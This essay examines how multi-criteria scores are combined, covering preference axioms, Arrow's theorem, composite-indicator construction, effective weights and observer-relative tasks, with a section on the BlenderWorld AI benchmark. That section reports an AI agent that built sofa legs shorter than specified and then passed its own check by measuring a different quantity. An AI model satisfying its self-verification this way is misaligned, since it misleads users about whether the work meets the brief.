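The client prefers X to Y, because Y breaks the condition. But once half the supply is Z, a piece with originality 5 and fit 9, he prefers mixing Z with Y to mixing it with X. This violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, so no score attached to single pieces can reproduce his preferences by averaging. Yet he doesn't seem unreasonable, since many organisations set a minimum average for one thing and maximise another. Violating an axiom counts against a goal only for someone who already thinks the axiom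 binds everyone.

The two papers hardly conflict on timing. The theorem of Bowling and colleagues concerns someone who already has complete preferences between all outcomes. Vamplew and colleagues worry about a designer who doesn't yet know the trade-off, or whose client will change it. One can always calculate a composite from a profile once the rule is known, but one can't recover the profile from the composite. That seems to me reason enough to store the profile, even for someone who believes the right number exists.

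### The reliable composer and the brilliant one

The scores discussed so far are for individual pieces. A score for a composer or a composing system has to cover many pieces written under different conditions.

Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, define intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks successfully, and argue that it belongs to an agent together with its context, including its tools, surroundings and other people. They contrast Crosby and Shevlin's "resilient expert", who does reasonably well on a range of moderately difficult tasks, with their "fragile genius", who is superb but only under narrow conditions. Barack and Jaegle say that we can't rank such agents in a single order, because performance has many dimensions. We can compare them on one task, or add the tasks up by a rule, but we have to supply that rule ourselves.

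Suppose the expert scores 6 on each of ten briefs, while the genius scores 10 on two and 3 on the other eight. Neither is better on every brief. A radio station that needs usable music every week can rank composers by their average score and should hire the expert, who averages 6 to the genius's 4.4. A record label that can discard eight pieces and release two can rank them by their best work and should hire the genius. Both measures are good single numbers, but they rank the two composers in opposite orders.

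Mathematicians call this a partial order, in which only some pairs have a clear winner. A third composer who scores 7 on every brief beats the expert by any sensible rule, but sensible rules can still disagree about whether he beats the genius.

Barack and Jaegle also claim, more radically, that comparing agents across contexts is ill-posed. This seems too strong. If the radio station only wants the music, it doesn't matter that one composer had a better studio. Barack and Jaegle themselves allow comparisons on a particular task, and accept that a score on a fixed set of tests under fixed conditions measures performance on those tests. But their argument does undermine reading that score as a measure of general ability.

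### Three listeners and no winner

Now give every listener a complete and consistent order, so that none of the problems above arises. Ana, Ben and Cleo rank three pieces.

| Listener | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | P | Q | R |
| Ben | Q | R | P |
| Cleo | R | P | Q |

Among Ana, Ben and Cleo, a majority prefers P to Q (Ana and Cleo), Q to R (Ana and Ben), and R to P (Ben and Cleo). Giving each option a single number can't represent these majority preferences, because P's number would have to be higher than Q's, Q's higher than R's, and R's higher than P's. The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of cycle in 1785.

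A jury that votes on pairs may not notice that its preferences are circular. If it compares P with Q first and then puts the winner against R, R wins. If it starts with Q against R, P wins, and if it starts with R against P, Q wins. The piece left out of the first vote always wins, so whoever sets the order of voting chooses the winner.

How often cycles occur depends on how people's tastes are related. If three listeners ranked three pieces at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations would give a cycle, or one in 18. For very large groups, the chance would be just under 9%. Real listeners don't rank at random, and shared taste makes cycles rarer. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that one common pattern of preferences prevents them. If everyone agrees on how to line the pieces up from traditional to experimental, and each listener likes pieces less the further they are from his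 favourite, an odd number of listeners can't produce a cycle. Cycles can still occur when tastes differ in several respects at once.

### Arrow's theorem

Majority voting is only one rule, and perhaps a better one would avoid the trouble. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every rule of a certain kind fails somewhere. The rule takes each listener's ranking and returns a ranking for the group. In the usual modern statement, with at least three pieces and a finite group of two or more listeners, no rule can satisfy all of these conditions:

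- *Any rankings allowed.* The rule works for every combination of rankings that the listeners might submit.
- *A proper order.* The group's ranking covers every pair of pieces and contains no cycles. Ties are fine.
- *Unanimity.* If every listener prefers P to Q, the group ranks P above Q.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* How the group ranks P against Q depends only on how each listener ranks P against Q, and not on where anyone puts R. (Despite the name, this isn't von Neumann and Morgenstern's axiom.)
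- *No dictator.* There is no listener whose preferences always become the group's, whatever the others think.

The general proof is longer, but it is easy to see why three listeners can't have a rule that also treats all listeners alike and all pieces alike. Independence then means that the result for any pair on which they split two to one depends only on that split. If the majority always wins, the rankings of Ana, Ben and Cleo produce a cycle, and if the minority always wins, they produce the same cycle backwards. So a two-to-one split must always mean a tie. But suppose the three rankings are P, Q, R; Q, P, R; and P, R, Q. The listeners split two to one on P against Q and on Q against R, so both pairs tie. P and R must therefore tie as well, but all three listeners prefer P to R, so unanimity requires P to rank above R.

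Familiar rules each violate one of the conditions. Majority voting can fail to produce a proper order. The Borda count, which gives a piece 2 points for each first place and 1 for each second, violates independence. If three listeners rank P, Q, R and two rank Q, R, P, then Q wins by 7 points to P's 6. If the two then change their ranking to Q, P, R, P wins by 8 to 7, although nobody has changed their mind about P and Q. Whether this is a serious defect is debatable. Putting R between Q and P arguably shows how far apart they are, but a composer who lost a prize because two jurors lowered their opinion of someone else's piece would probably object.

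The theorem also applies to a single listener who judges pieces on craft, originality and fit to the brief. Suppose the scores give only an order on each criterion, and these three orders match Ana's, Ben's and Cleo's rankings. A listener who prefers whichever piece wins on more criteria will then have cyclic preferences. Any rule for combining such orders must violate at least one of Arrow's conditions. Letting craft alone decide, for example, violates the condition that rules out a dictator.

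### Using scores instead of ranks

The rules Arrow considered use only rankings. Ana's ranking is the same whether she thinks Q is almost as good as P or far worse. If the listeners submit scores instead and the jury adds them up, the comparison between P and Q depends only on their own scores, no listener is a dictator, and the totals can't form a cycle.

Here are scores that match the three rankings above.

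| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| Ben | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Cleo | 7 | 3 | 8 |
| Total | 21 | 16 | 16 |
| Ben, using the whole scale | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| New total | 16 | 19 | 15 |

P wins easily. But Ben uses only the middle of the scale. If his scores form an interval scale, we can multiply them by 5 and subtract 25 without losing any information about his preferences. His 5, 6 and 7 become 0, 5 and 10, and Q wins.

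So addition assumes that a one-point step means as much for Ben as it does for Ana. If different listeners score different pieces, one listener's 7 must also mean the same as another's, or a piece that happens to get a harsh listener will unfairly lose marks. The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that interval-scale scores, though finer than rankings, don't escape Arrow's result unless one person's scale can be compared with another's.

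A jury can stretch everyone's scores so that each listener's favourite piece gets 10 and their least favourite gets 0. This treats the listeners equally in one sense, but it assumes that the gap between best and worst matters equally to all of them, and someone who finds every piece pleasant may care little which one wins. It also breaks independence again, because adding one terrible piece squeezes everyone's scores for the others together. We compare strength of feeling between people whenever we let the person who minds more choose the music, but the numbers on a score sheet don't contain that comparison.

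### The part one ranking can express

Most real results fall somewhere between a perfect ranking and a perfect cycle. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) separates the part of pairwise results that ratings can express from the part they can't.

The log-odds for a pair of pieces is the logarithm of the odds that the first beats the second. A piece's rating is the average of its log-odds against all the pieces, counting zero against itself. The difference between two pieces' ratings is the *transitive* part of their log-odds, and the remainder is the *cyclic* part. The ratings reproduce all the odds if and only if the log-odds around every loop of three pieces add up to zero.

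The Bradley–Terry example passes this test because the sum around the loop is log 2 + log 2 − log 4 = 0. If A and C had split their 30 comparisons evenly, the sum would have been log 2 + log 2 − log 1, or about 1.39 in natural logarithms. The ratings would then be 0.23 for A, 0 for B and −0.23 for C. Based on these ratings, A should beat B 56% of the time and beat C 61% of the time, but the actual figures would be 67% and 50%. With Ana, Ben and Cleo's votes, all three ratings are zero and the whole result is cyclic.

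Balduzzi and colleagues found a cycle among programs that play Go. One version of AlphaGo beat another in 70% of their games. The losing version beat a program called Zen almost every time, and Zen beat the first version in 60% of games. Elo ratings, the kind used in chess, predicted the wrong favourite in two of these three match-ups. When the researchers gave each program two more numbers to describe the cyclic part, the predicted favourite was correct in all three.

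With only 30 comparisons per pair, chance alone will produce some cyclic part, so a small one is not a concern. A large one shows that a single rating misses something, which could be one listener's inconsistent taste or disagreement among many consistent listeners.

The same paper identifies another weakness of averages, that they depend on what else is in the collection. If someone enters a near-copy of R in the contest between P, Q and R, then Q, which beats R, gets a second win, and P, which loses to R, gets a second defeat. Q's average rises above P's although nobody's opinion has changed. Near-duplicate criteria can distort a composite score in the same way. Balduzzi and colleagues propose weighting the entries by a game-theoretic method, Nash averaging, under which R and its copy share the weight that R had alone. When they applied it to 20 players of 54 Atari video games, the human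 player tied for first place with the best programs of the time. They acknowledge that the user no longer controls the weights under this method. A music jury might reasonably object, since deciding what matters is much of its job.

### What the critics would report instead

The simplest alternative is to publish a profile of separate scores. Rabinowicz observes that even where a single number can't represent how two items compare, a list of numbers might. Readers can then apply their own weights, but they also have to decide for themselves how the items compare.

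A jury can go one step further and remove every piece that another piece dominates. In the running example, this removes C and leaves A and B. The economist Amartya Sen defended a similar theory of choice, which lets one pick any option as long as no other is better. This works well with few criteria, but with many it removes hardly any pieces. If 100 pieces have unrelated scores on three criteria, on average about 14 of them are undominated. With eight criteria, about 82 are, so scoring every piece on all eight eliminates only about 18. The undominated set is smaller if pieces that do well on one criterion tend to do well on others.

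Someone who is free to choose any undominated piece can also end up worse off after several choices. A concert organiser has programmed A+ and swaps it for B, which is no worse. Later he swaps B for the original A, which is no worse than B. Each swap was permissible, but he now has a worse piece than he started with. Broome's remedy is to let earlier choices count. By taking B instead of A+, the organiser also decided in favour of B over anything worse than A+, and he should stick to that unless he is prepared to disown his first decision. Chang thinks that when options are on a par, we can commit to one and so give ourselves a reason to stay with it. Either remedy works, but both require the organiser to remember his earlier choices, which someone with a complete ranking never has to do.

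The last option is to publish several rankings. A competition could publish one for each juror, or one for each set of weights that people seriously defend, and claim that one piece is better than another only where all the rankings agree. Listeners 1 and 2 both rank A and B above C, but they disagree about the order of A and B. The competition could also report how much the result depends on the weights. A comes first under about 55% of all possible weightings of the three criteria, and B under nearly all the rest. But that 55% is itself a single number, and calculating it means treating every weighting as equally likely, which no listener has any reason to accept.

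## The case for composites: how marks and indices are built

An examiner marking 300 compositions has to produce a list of results, and a stated rule for combining criterion scores lets each candidate see how the examiner reached the grade. People who build marks and indices can accept most of the case against a single number, including that it discards the profile of scores across criteria and that somebody had to choose the weights. They see a composite as a deliberate simplification, useful to anyone who knows the rule.

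Governments compare countries in the same way. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, and the European Commission's research centre wrote a widely used manual for this, the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008). It cites a count of more than 160 composite indicators and quotes a description of two camps. "Aggregators" think a summary figure captures something real and attracts press and political attention. "Non-aggregators" would publish only the separate indicators, because they think the weights used to combine them are arbitrary. The handbook takes neither side. It compares building a composite to building a mathematical model, which depends more on the modeller's skill than on agreed scientific rules. It says a composite should be judged by whether it suits its purpose and whether other experts accept it.

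### Choosing and scoring the criteria

For a music jury, the handbook's ten steps reduce to six: choose the criteria, score the performance on each, put the scores on a common scale, set the weights, combine the scores and report the result.

The first step can matter more than all the later arithmetic, since a quality that nobody scores has a weight of zero. The handbook also warns against mixing inputs with outputs. An index of how well countries innovate should count new products and leave out research spending, except when measuring how much each country got for that spending. Similarly, a teacher may want to reward a pupil for the hours spent on a piece, but those hours don't belong in a score for the piece itself.

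Scores are often missing, and there is no neutral way to fill the gaps. Suppose a juror forgets to score B for fit to the brief. If the jury averages the two scores it has, B gets 7.5 and beats A. If it fills the gap with the average fit of the other two pieces, which is 7, B gets 7.33 and still beats A. The juror would have given a 6, which would have produced a tie. The jury could ask the juror for the missing score. Among methods for filling gaps, the handbook favours those that try several plausible values, because they show how uncertain the result is.

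### Putting the scores on a common scale

Craft, originality and fit are all marked out of 10, but the jury used different ranges of that scale, so the marks may not be directly comparable. Among the three pieces, originality runs from 4 to 9 and fit only from 6 to 8.

Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, describe the two usual remedies. The more common is min-max normalisation, which gives the worst entry on each criterion 0 and the best entry 1:

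rescaled score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest).

A then scores 1, 0 and 1, an average of 0.67, and B scores 0.25, 1 and 0, an average of 0.42, which breaks the tie in A's favour. The alternative, standardisation, subtracts the criterion's mean from each score and divides the result by the criterion's standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. A wins again, by 0.69 to 0.10. Both methods favour A because they stretch the narrow range of fit scores, where A leads, and compress the wide range of originality scores, where B leads.

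Adding a fourth entry can change this result. Suppose D gets 1 for craft, 4 for originality and 1 for fit. D widens the ranges for craft and fit, so min-max normalisation shrinks A's lead on those criteria, and B now wins by 0.78 to 0.67. The handbook warns that extreme values can become unintended benchmarks. The jury can avoid the problem by fixing the end points in advance. Fixing them at 0 and 10 brings back the original marks and the tie. This is defensible if the jurors have agreed what 0 and 10 mean on each criterion.

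Fixed end points also keep scores comparable from one year's competition to the next. Standardised scores stop being comparable when the mean and spread change, and Paruolo and colleagues add that they may work badly when a few entries are far from the rest. Stretching and shifting the scores generally can't give all criteria both the same range and the same standard deviation, so a builder has to choose which to equalise.

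One way round the problem is to multiply the scores instead of adding them. *Add or Multiply?*, a tutorial on choosing with several criteria, recommends this because adding produces markedly different rankings depending on how the scores are normalised. If a jury multiplies, marking craft out of 5 instead of 10 halves every piece's product but doesn't change the order. However, multiplication needs a meaningful zero. On the original marks, B's product is 324 and A's is 288. If the jury had marked originality from 2 to 12, with steps of the same size, A would win by 432 to 396.

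### Choosing the weights

In a weighted average, the ratio of two weights is the exchange rate between the two criteria. Listener 1 gives craft twice the weight of originality, so one extra mark for craft offsets the loss of two marks for originality.

Paruolo and colleagues describe one way to set these rates, called budget allocation, in which each expert divides 100 tokens among the criteria, giving more to those that matter more. Other methods take the weights from the data. Principal component analysis, for example, can choose the weights that make the composite vary as much as possible between entries. Such weights are hard to explain to anyone who wants to know what the index rewards, and the builders of an index of product market regulation dropped the method for a simpler one. The handbook also lists a "benefit of the doubt" approach, which scores each entry with the weights that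 give it the highest score. A and B would then both get top marks, A with all its weight on craft and B with all its weight on originality, so the method would not help in awarding a single prize.

### Combining the scores

Here are four rules applied to the original marks, with equal weights.

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 7.00 | 7.00 | 5.00 |
| Geometric mean | 6.60 | 6.87 | 4.93 |
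| Mean with a penalty for imbalance | 6.33 | 6.71 | 4.87 |
| Lowest score | 4 | 6 | 4 |

The rules differ in how much compensation they allow. The arithmetic mean allows full compensation, since a mark gained on one score offsets a mark lost on another. The geometric mean is the cube root of the product of the three scores, so an extra mark is worth more where the score is low. If A's composer raises craft from 9 to 10, the geometric mean rises from 6.60 to 6.84. Raising originality from 4 to 5 instead brings it to 7.11. Using the lowest score as the result allows no compensation, so only a higher originality score can raise A's result.

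A jury can also keep the arithmetic mean and add a minimum. Suppose a piece passes if it averages at least 6 and scores at least 5 on every criterion. B passes, while A fails on originality. Rules like this make sense when failure on one criterion ruins a piece, as when one written for a school choir contains notes the children can't sing. But they also let a one-point difference on one criterion outweigh larger differences on the others. A piece with scores of 10, 4 and 10 fails, while one with 5, 5 and 8 passes.

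The third row of the table uses a gentler device, from an index named after the Italian statisticians Matteo Mazziotta and Adriano Pareto:

score = mean − variance / mean,

where the variance is the square of the standard deviation of the piece's own scores. A and B both have a mean of 7, but A's scores have a variance of 4.67 and B's only 2, so A loses 0.67 and B 0.29. Italy's national statistics office has used the index for well-being, where a high score on one aspect of life shouldn't completely hide a low score on another. For harmful things such as poverty, the index adds the penalty instead of subtracting it.

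Applied to raw marks, the formula can lower a piece's score when the piece improves. A piece with marks of 8, 2 and 2 scores 2.00, but raising its craft mark from 8 to 10 reduces the score to 1.62, even though no mark has fallen. The real index largely avoids this by first rescaling every criterion to a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. On that scale, raising a mark would lower the index only if the mark were already about 50% above the piece's own average. But this rescaling is a form of standardisation, which favours A. With it, A beats B by 106.0 to 100.2, and the penalty takes less than one point from either piece. The choice of scale therefore determines the result, although someone reading about the index would probably expect the penalty to do so.

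### Stated and effective weights

An exam has two papers with equal weights, one in composition and one in music history. The composition marks have a standard deviation of 15, and the history marks, which bunch together, have a standard deviation of 5. The correlation between them is 0.5. We can divide the variance of the total, S, between the papers with the formula

share of paper x = w × cov(x, S) / var(S),

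where w is the paper's weight and the covariance, cov, measures how far two sets of marks vary together.

The covariance between the two papers is 0.5 × 15 × 5 = 37.5. If the total is the sum of the papers, its variance is 225 + 25 + 2 × 37.5 = 325. Composition's share of that variance is (225 + 37.5) / 325, or 81%, and history's is (25 + 37.5) / 325, or 19%. Averaging the papers instead of adding them gives the same shares. Most of the difference between high and low totals therefore comes from composition, even though the papers have equal weights under the regulations.

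Paruolo and colleagues trace these "effective weights" to work by the psychometricians Stanley and Wang in 1968. Whether the gap is a fault depends on why the history marks are close together. If the candidates know about the same amount of history, the history paper should have little influence on their order. But if the examiners were reluctant to give high or low marks, the exam ranks candidates mainly on composition while still being presented as a joint exam.

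Standardising the marks restores equal shares when there are two papers, but it may not when there are three or more. Paruolo and colleagues imagine a dean who rates her staff on publications, teaching and administration, all standardised and equally weighted. If teaching and administration correlate at 0.7 with each other and not at all with publications, publications have a 23% share and the other two almost 39% each. The two correlated criteria reinforce each other, so a researcher could fairly complain that the dean undervalues publications.

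Effective weights can also be negative. If craft has a standard deviation of 3, originality has one of 1 and their correlation is −0.5, their shares in an equally weighted total are 107% and −7%. The negative figure means that more original pieces tend to have lower totals. Paruolo and colleagues object that a negative number can't be a portion of the variance. They prefer to measure how much of the composite's variance would disappear, on average, if a criterion were held fixed. When the criterion and the composite are linearly related, this is their squared correlation. By that measure, the figures for the dean's three criteria are 0.23, 0.66 and 0.66. They needn't add up to one, because related criteria carry some of the same information.

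The same measure gives results that don't match the stated weights in the 2008 world university ranking of the *Times Higher Education Supplement*. Recruiters' opinions had a stated weight of 10%, and the ratio of teachers to students had 20%. On a straight-line fit, holding recruiters' opinions constant would remove 45% of the variance in the overall score, while holding the teaching ratio constant would remove only 19%. A university that relied on the published weights would have misjudged what separated it from its rivals.

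Beauducel and Kock (2026), in *Purely analytic composites*, correct for this by adjusting the weights for the correlations between the criteria, so that each criterion's squared correlation with the composite is in the intended proportion to the others. The dean would have to give publications 46% of the weight and the other two criteria 27% each. They see little justification for letting incidental features of the data alter weights chosen on principle.

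But their correction can drastically change the exchange rates between criteria. Suppose craft has a correlation of 0.7 with both originality and fit, which have a correlation of only 0.2 with each other. Giving all three the same influence requires weights of 0.75 for originality, 0.75 for fit and −0.5 for craft, so a composer would lose half a mark for every mark gained in craft. Paruolo and colleagues found that correlations often make the stated importance impossible to achieve without negative weights. A competition is probably better off using weights that composers can understand as exchange rates and publishing the effective weights beside them as a check.

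### When the weights hardly matter

Arguing about weights is sometimes wasted effort. Suppose listeners 1 and 2 judge a large field of pieces on craft, originality and fit, and scores on all three criteria have the same spread. One listener gives double weight to craft and the other to originality. If every pair of criteria has a correlation of 0.5, the two listeners' composites correlate at 0.95. If the criteria are uncorrelated, the figure is 0.83. If craft and originality have a correlation of −0.5 with each other and none with fit, it is 0.63. So weights matter most when pieces that are strong on one criterion tend to be weak on another.

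The number of criteria matters too. In 1938 the statistician Samuel Wilks showed, in *Weighting systems for linear functions of correlated variables*, that when many criteria are positively correlated, almost any two sets of positive weights produce nearly the same composite. If ten criteria all correlate with one another at 0.5, doubling the weight of five of them gives a composite that correlates at 0.995 with the equally weighted one. Even then, changing the weights can reverse the order of two pieces that have close scores but opposite strengths.

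In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes presented evidence that formulas with equal weights predict outcomes such as students' grades better than expert intuition does. Formulas with the best-fitting weights were already known to do this. One reason equal weights work is that they aren't fitted to a sample, so they can't pick up its chance patterns as fitted weights do.

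Dawes's most memorable example, which Harford (2026) retells in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, subtracts how often a couple argues from how often they have sex. All 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they had sex, and 28 of the 30 happy couples had sex more often than they argued, so the rule classified 40 of 42 couples correctly. The sample is tiny, though Harford reports that later small studies agreed, and Dawes didn't think the conclusion profound.

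Dawes's evidence is encouraging for anyone who has to use equal weights, but it concerns cases where the formula can be checked against an outcome, such as students' later college grades. A jury judging songs has no comparable outcome. It could use sales, but the composite would then forecast popularity, and the best weights for that may not be the best for judging quality.

### One overall mark or several

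The rules described so far apply to analytic marking, in which the examiner scores each criterion and a formula combines the scores. In holistic marking, the examiner considers the whole piece and gives it one mark.

An examiner who marks holistically can apply preferences that no weighted sum can represent, such as rewarding original ideas only when the craft is good enough to support them. She can also reward a quality that nobody thought to list. But she applies weights she has never stated and may not know, although an outsider can sometimes work them out. If listener 1 had announced only overall marks of 7.5, 6.75 and 5.0 for the three pieces, and we knew they were weighted averages of the criterion scores, only his actual weights of a half, a quarter and a quarter would fit. A real examiner is less consistent, so estimating her weights would take many more pieces.

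Analytic marking shows the composer where the marks went, but the separate scores may be less separate than they look. A lovely opening can lift an examiner's opinion of the craft, the originality and the fit all at once, which psychologists call a halo effect. An examiner can also decide on the total first and then adjust the criterion scores until they add up to it. In either case the profile is mostly one overall impression written down three times. A cautious exam board could ask for both kinds of mark and look again at any piece where they differ widely. (How closely a second examiner would repeat either mark is a separate question.)

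### Measuring a trait or defining one

Some composites estimate something that exists independently of the formula. Suppose a teacher tests a pupil's ear by playing twenty short melodies for the pupil to write down. One underlying skill presumably affects all twenty results, so they should correlate, and the teacher could replace a few melodies without changing what the total means. Psychometricians call such a composite reflective, because the scores reflect the trait.

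In a formative composite the components define the thing measured. The statistician Filomena Maggino gives the example of satisfaction with life as a combination of satisfaction with family, work, income and so on, weighted by how much each matters to the person. Family and work don't have to go together for the combination to make sense. But someone who removes family from the list has changed what the score is about. (Beauducel and Kock avoid the word "formative" because it has acquired too many meanings. They speak of composites that summarise indicators for a decision, and distinguish these from estimates of an underlying variable.)

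The overall mark for a composition is closer to a formative measure. Craft, originality and fit to the brief are different qualities, so dropping originality would change what the mark measures. A single criterion may still be reflective. If jurors rate craft separately in the opening, the middle and the ending, the three ratings may measure the same skill.

The difference matters when results on one item don't correlate with the rest. In a test of the ear, a melody like this is suspect, and a builder might drop it. In a formative composite, a criterion like this may be valuable because it adds something the others miss. According to the handbook, principal component analysis gives little weight to indicators that don't move with the others. In a music competition, it could give originality almost no weight just because original composers are no better or worse than others at craft. By contrast,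 people often assume that a general ability underlies AI systems' test scores, and that assumption requires evidence that the results move together.

### BlenderWorld's fused score

*BlenderWorld*, the test of AI agents that build 3D scenes, shows how these choices work out in a current composite. Its even split between rubric and quality ratings comes from the formula

fused score = λ × rubric score + (1 − λ) × quality score,

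with the mixing constant λ set at 0.5. In the rubric score, major requirements count three times, secondary ones twice and details once. Both scores go up to 100, but the quality ratings start at 1 out of 10, so the quality score can't fall below 10, whereas the rubric score can reach 0.

Weighting the rubric and quality scores equally doesn't give them equal influence. Across the 13 systems tested, the average rubric scores have a standard deviation of about 17 points, compared with about 10 for the average quality scores. Under the effective-weight formula, the rubric accounts for 63% of the variance in the overall results and quality for 37%.

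To test how much the mixing constant matters, the researchers recalculated the ranking with λ at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Only the systems in seventh and eighth place swapped, so ranking by visual quality alone gives almost the same order as ranking by the requirements alone. The two scores agree less on individual works. Their rank correlation across 2,899 works was only 0.63, since some met every requirement but looked poor, and others looked good but ignored parts of the brief. Averaging over 223 tasks hides most of these differences, which is fine for choosing a system but not for choosing between two scenes.

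To compare the scores with human preferences, three people judged each of 150 pairs of works, and at least two of them agreed on 147 pairs. With the automated judge used for the main results, the rubric score matched the majority in 73% of those 147 pairs, the quality score in 80% and the fused score in 83%. This is decent evidence that each half captures something the other misses. Part of the rubric's deficit may come from ties, which yes-or-no criteria easily produce and which counted as errors unless the people also called a tie. On the 70 pairs with the closest scores, the fused score matched the majority only 69% of the time, so small differences in it are not very reliable.

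Besides the composite, the paper reports each half separately and a much stricter figure, the percentage of tasks on which a system satisfies every yes-or-no criterion. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has the highest composite score, 79.9, but satisfies every criterion on only 42.2% of tasks. A submission without an editable project file gets zero however good its pictures are, a minimum requirement in a score that otherwise lets strengths offset weaknesses.

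One task asked for a sofa with wooden legs 150 mm long, plus casters. Anthropic's Opus 5 made the legs 102 mm long and put them on 48 mm casters, then passed its own check by measuring the total height of 150 mm. Its sofa had better lighting and a higher quality score than GPT-6 Astra's, but a lower rubric score. In the fused score, good lighting can partly make up for short legs, so a furniture maker would also need to see the failed criterion.

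## The case for writing the observer into the task

Supporters of the fourth view would put the weights behind a composite score in the brief, because a composer may otherwise not see them until the results sheet. They accept that "compose a good piece" has no single score, but argue that "compose a piece that listener 1 would rate highly" does, and that whoever sets a task can often say which listener they have in mind.

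### A score with the observer in it

Let s(x, o) be the score that observer o gives to piece x. In the running example,

s(A, listener 1) = 7.5 and s(B, listener 1) = 6.75,

s(A, listener 2) = 6.25 and s(B, listener 2) = 7.5.

As we saw, no function of the piece alone can match both listeners' ratings. But once we fix the observer, the score depends only on the piece. "Compose a piece that listener 1 would rate at least 7" is a definite task, at which A succeeds and B fails.

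Words like "left" work the same way. Two people facing each other across a street disagree about whether the bakery is on the left, but they can agree that it is on the left for someone walking north. Listener 2 can likewise find A dull and still agree that listener 1 would give it 7.5, which he can check by asking her.

The person setting the task can name an observer or describe one. A client who asks a composer to "write something I'll like" has named herself. Her verdict is final, but the composer has little guidance. If she instead describes an observer who gives craft half the weight and originality and fit a quarter each, the composer knows what to aim for and other people can judge the piece in her absence. Their own judgement still affects the result, because they have to decide how much craft the piece shows.

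### Choi's evaluators and Chollet's tasks

Choi treats a task as a mapping from inputs to correct outputs, so his theory of intelligence needs a way to tell which outputs are correct. Even a sum needs a stated number system, since 1 + 1 = 0 is correct in one that contains only 0 and 1. For aesthetic judgement and open-ended creative work, he says, correctness depends on a population of evaluators. If nobody specifies that population, correctness is relative to whoever happens to judge. Specifying it sets a standard for songs, as the rules of arithmetic do for sums. Someone could specify it with, for example, the preference data that developers use to train a reward model (a program that predicts which outputs people will prefer).

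The comparison with arithmetic slightly overstates how much preference data settles. The procedure for adding and carrying determines the answer to every sum, including sums nobody has done. Preference data covers only the pieces that people have heard, so a reward model's scores for other pieces are predictions. Two reward models trained on the same data can score a new song differently, and only the listeners can say which score is right.

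Choi also needs a way to count different outputs, so that a system gets no credit for paraphrasing itself. In practice, that count also depends on the observer. In his example, a text-compression program treats "a lovely dog" and "an adorable dog" as almost identical, while a poet hears two distinct descriptions. A client who orders ten different songs may feel that she has received one song ten times. Choi appeals to an ideal judge with unlimited computing power, whom real judges only approximate. The client can't consult such a judge, so she has to specify in her brief how different the songs should be.

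In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) formally defines a task as having a current state, a rule that generates situations, a rule that updates the state after each response, and a scoring function that gives each response a single number. Because the scoring function is part of the task, writing a song for listener 1 and writing one for listener 2 are different tasks, even if the rest of the brief is identical. Chollet allows the scoring function to be random, which leaves room for a listener who doesn't always give the same song the same mark.

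He also defines a task-value function, which assigns a value to reaching a given level of skill at a given task, and calls it the "subjective frame of reference" of his definition of intelligence. A film studio might have four times as much use for music that pleases listener 1 as for music that pleases listener 2. It could then assign a value of 4 to averaging 7 with listener 1 and a value of 1 to averaging 7 with listener 2. This function weights whole tasks against each other, while the scoring function determines how much craft counts within a piece.

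Chollet would object to "write something I'll like", though. He criticises the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation, because it leaves the decision to unreliable judges who have no clear definitions or procedures. A brief that describes what the judge should listen for at least partly answers that criticism.

### What the weights settle

Suppose the brief gives craft half the weight and the other two criteria a quarter each. Everyone who accepts the criterion scores must then rank A above B, by 7.5 to 6.75, including listener 2, who would still rather hear B.

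The brief doesn't settle whether B's originality deserves a 9, but that dispute can't change the result here, because even a 10 would raise B only to 7.0. A dispute about craft can, because if an examiner gives A 7 for craft instead of 9, A's total falls to 6.5 and B wins. Each mark of disagreement on a criterion changes the total by that criterion's weight, so under this brief one mark on craft matters twice as much as one on originality.

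If the brief used listener 2's weights, the 9 would matter a lot, because anyone who gave B less than 6.5 for originality would put A first. A client could reduce such disputes by giving most of the weight to qualities people judge alike, such as the length of the piece, but the marks would then be consistent mainly about something she doesn't much care about.

### Four sources of disagreement

Two examiners can give the same piece different marks for four reasons. They may weight the criteria differently, or they may understand a criterion differently. One may care about something that isn't on the list. And an examiner may simply not give the same mark twice. A simple model of one examiner's mark is

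mark = Σ (weight × criterion score) + effect of unstated criteria + chance variation.

Here is how two examiners might mark piece A, first with examiner 2 using his own weights and then with both using the brief's.

| | Examiner 1 | Examiner 2, own weights | Examiner 2, brief's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craft | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Originality | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Fit to the brief | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 5.25 | 7.0 |
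| Dislikes the ending | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Having a bad day | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Mark | 7.5 | 4.5 | 6.25 |

The brief reduces the gap from 3 marks to 1.25. It removes all the disagreement about weights, provided examiner 2 applies them, and it halves the effect of the dispute over originality because that criterion now counts for less.

The rest of that dispute may come from how the examiners understand the word. Perhaps examiner 1 gives credit for unusual harmony and examiner 2 listens only for new melodies. The brief could say that harmony counts, which would end this disagreement, but examiners can also disagree about the words in a definition. Pearson's *GCSE Music*, a guide to marking compositions by pupils aged about 16, distinguishes "obvious" misjudgements from "obtrusive" ones. Both are clearly noticeable, but only the obvious ones are acceptable. This helps examiners who might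 have thought the difference was one of loudness or frequency, but they still have to decide what they find acceptable.

A brief can include a criterion only after somebody has thought of it. Arabzadeh, Kiseleva and colleagues (2024), in *Towards better Human-Agent Alignment*, give the example of a user asking an AI system for a recipe or a joke. The user wants the food to taste good and the joke to be funny, but perhaps the recipe should also be cheap and the joke inoffensive. Whoever writes the brief can rule out every criterion that isn't listed. Examiner 2 would then ignore the ending, and the gap would shrink by half a mark. But if the ending is bad, the examiners would be closer to agreeing on a mark that is too high.

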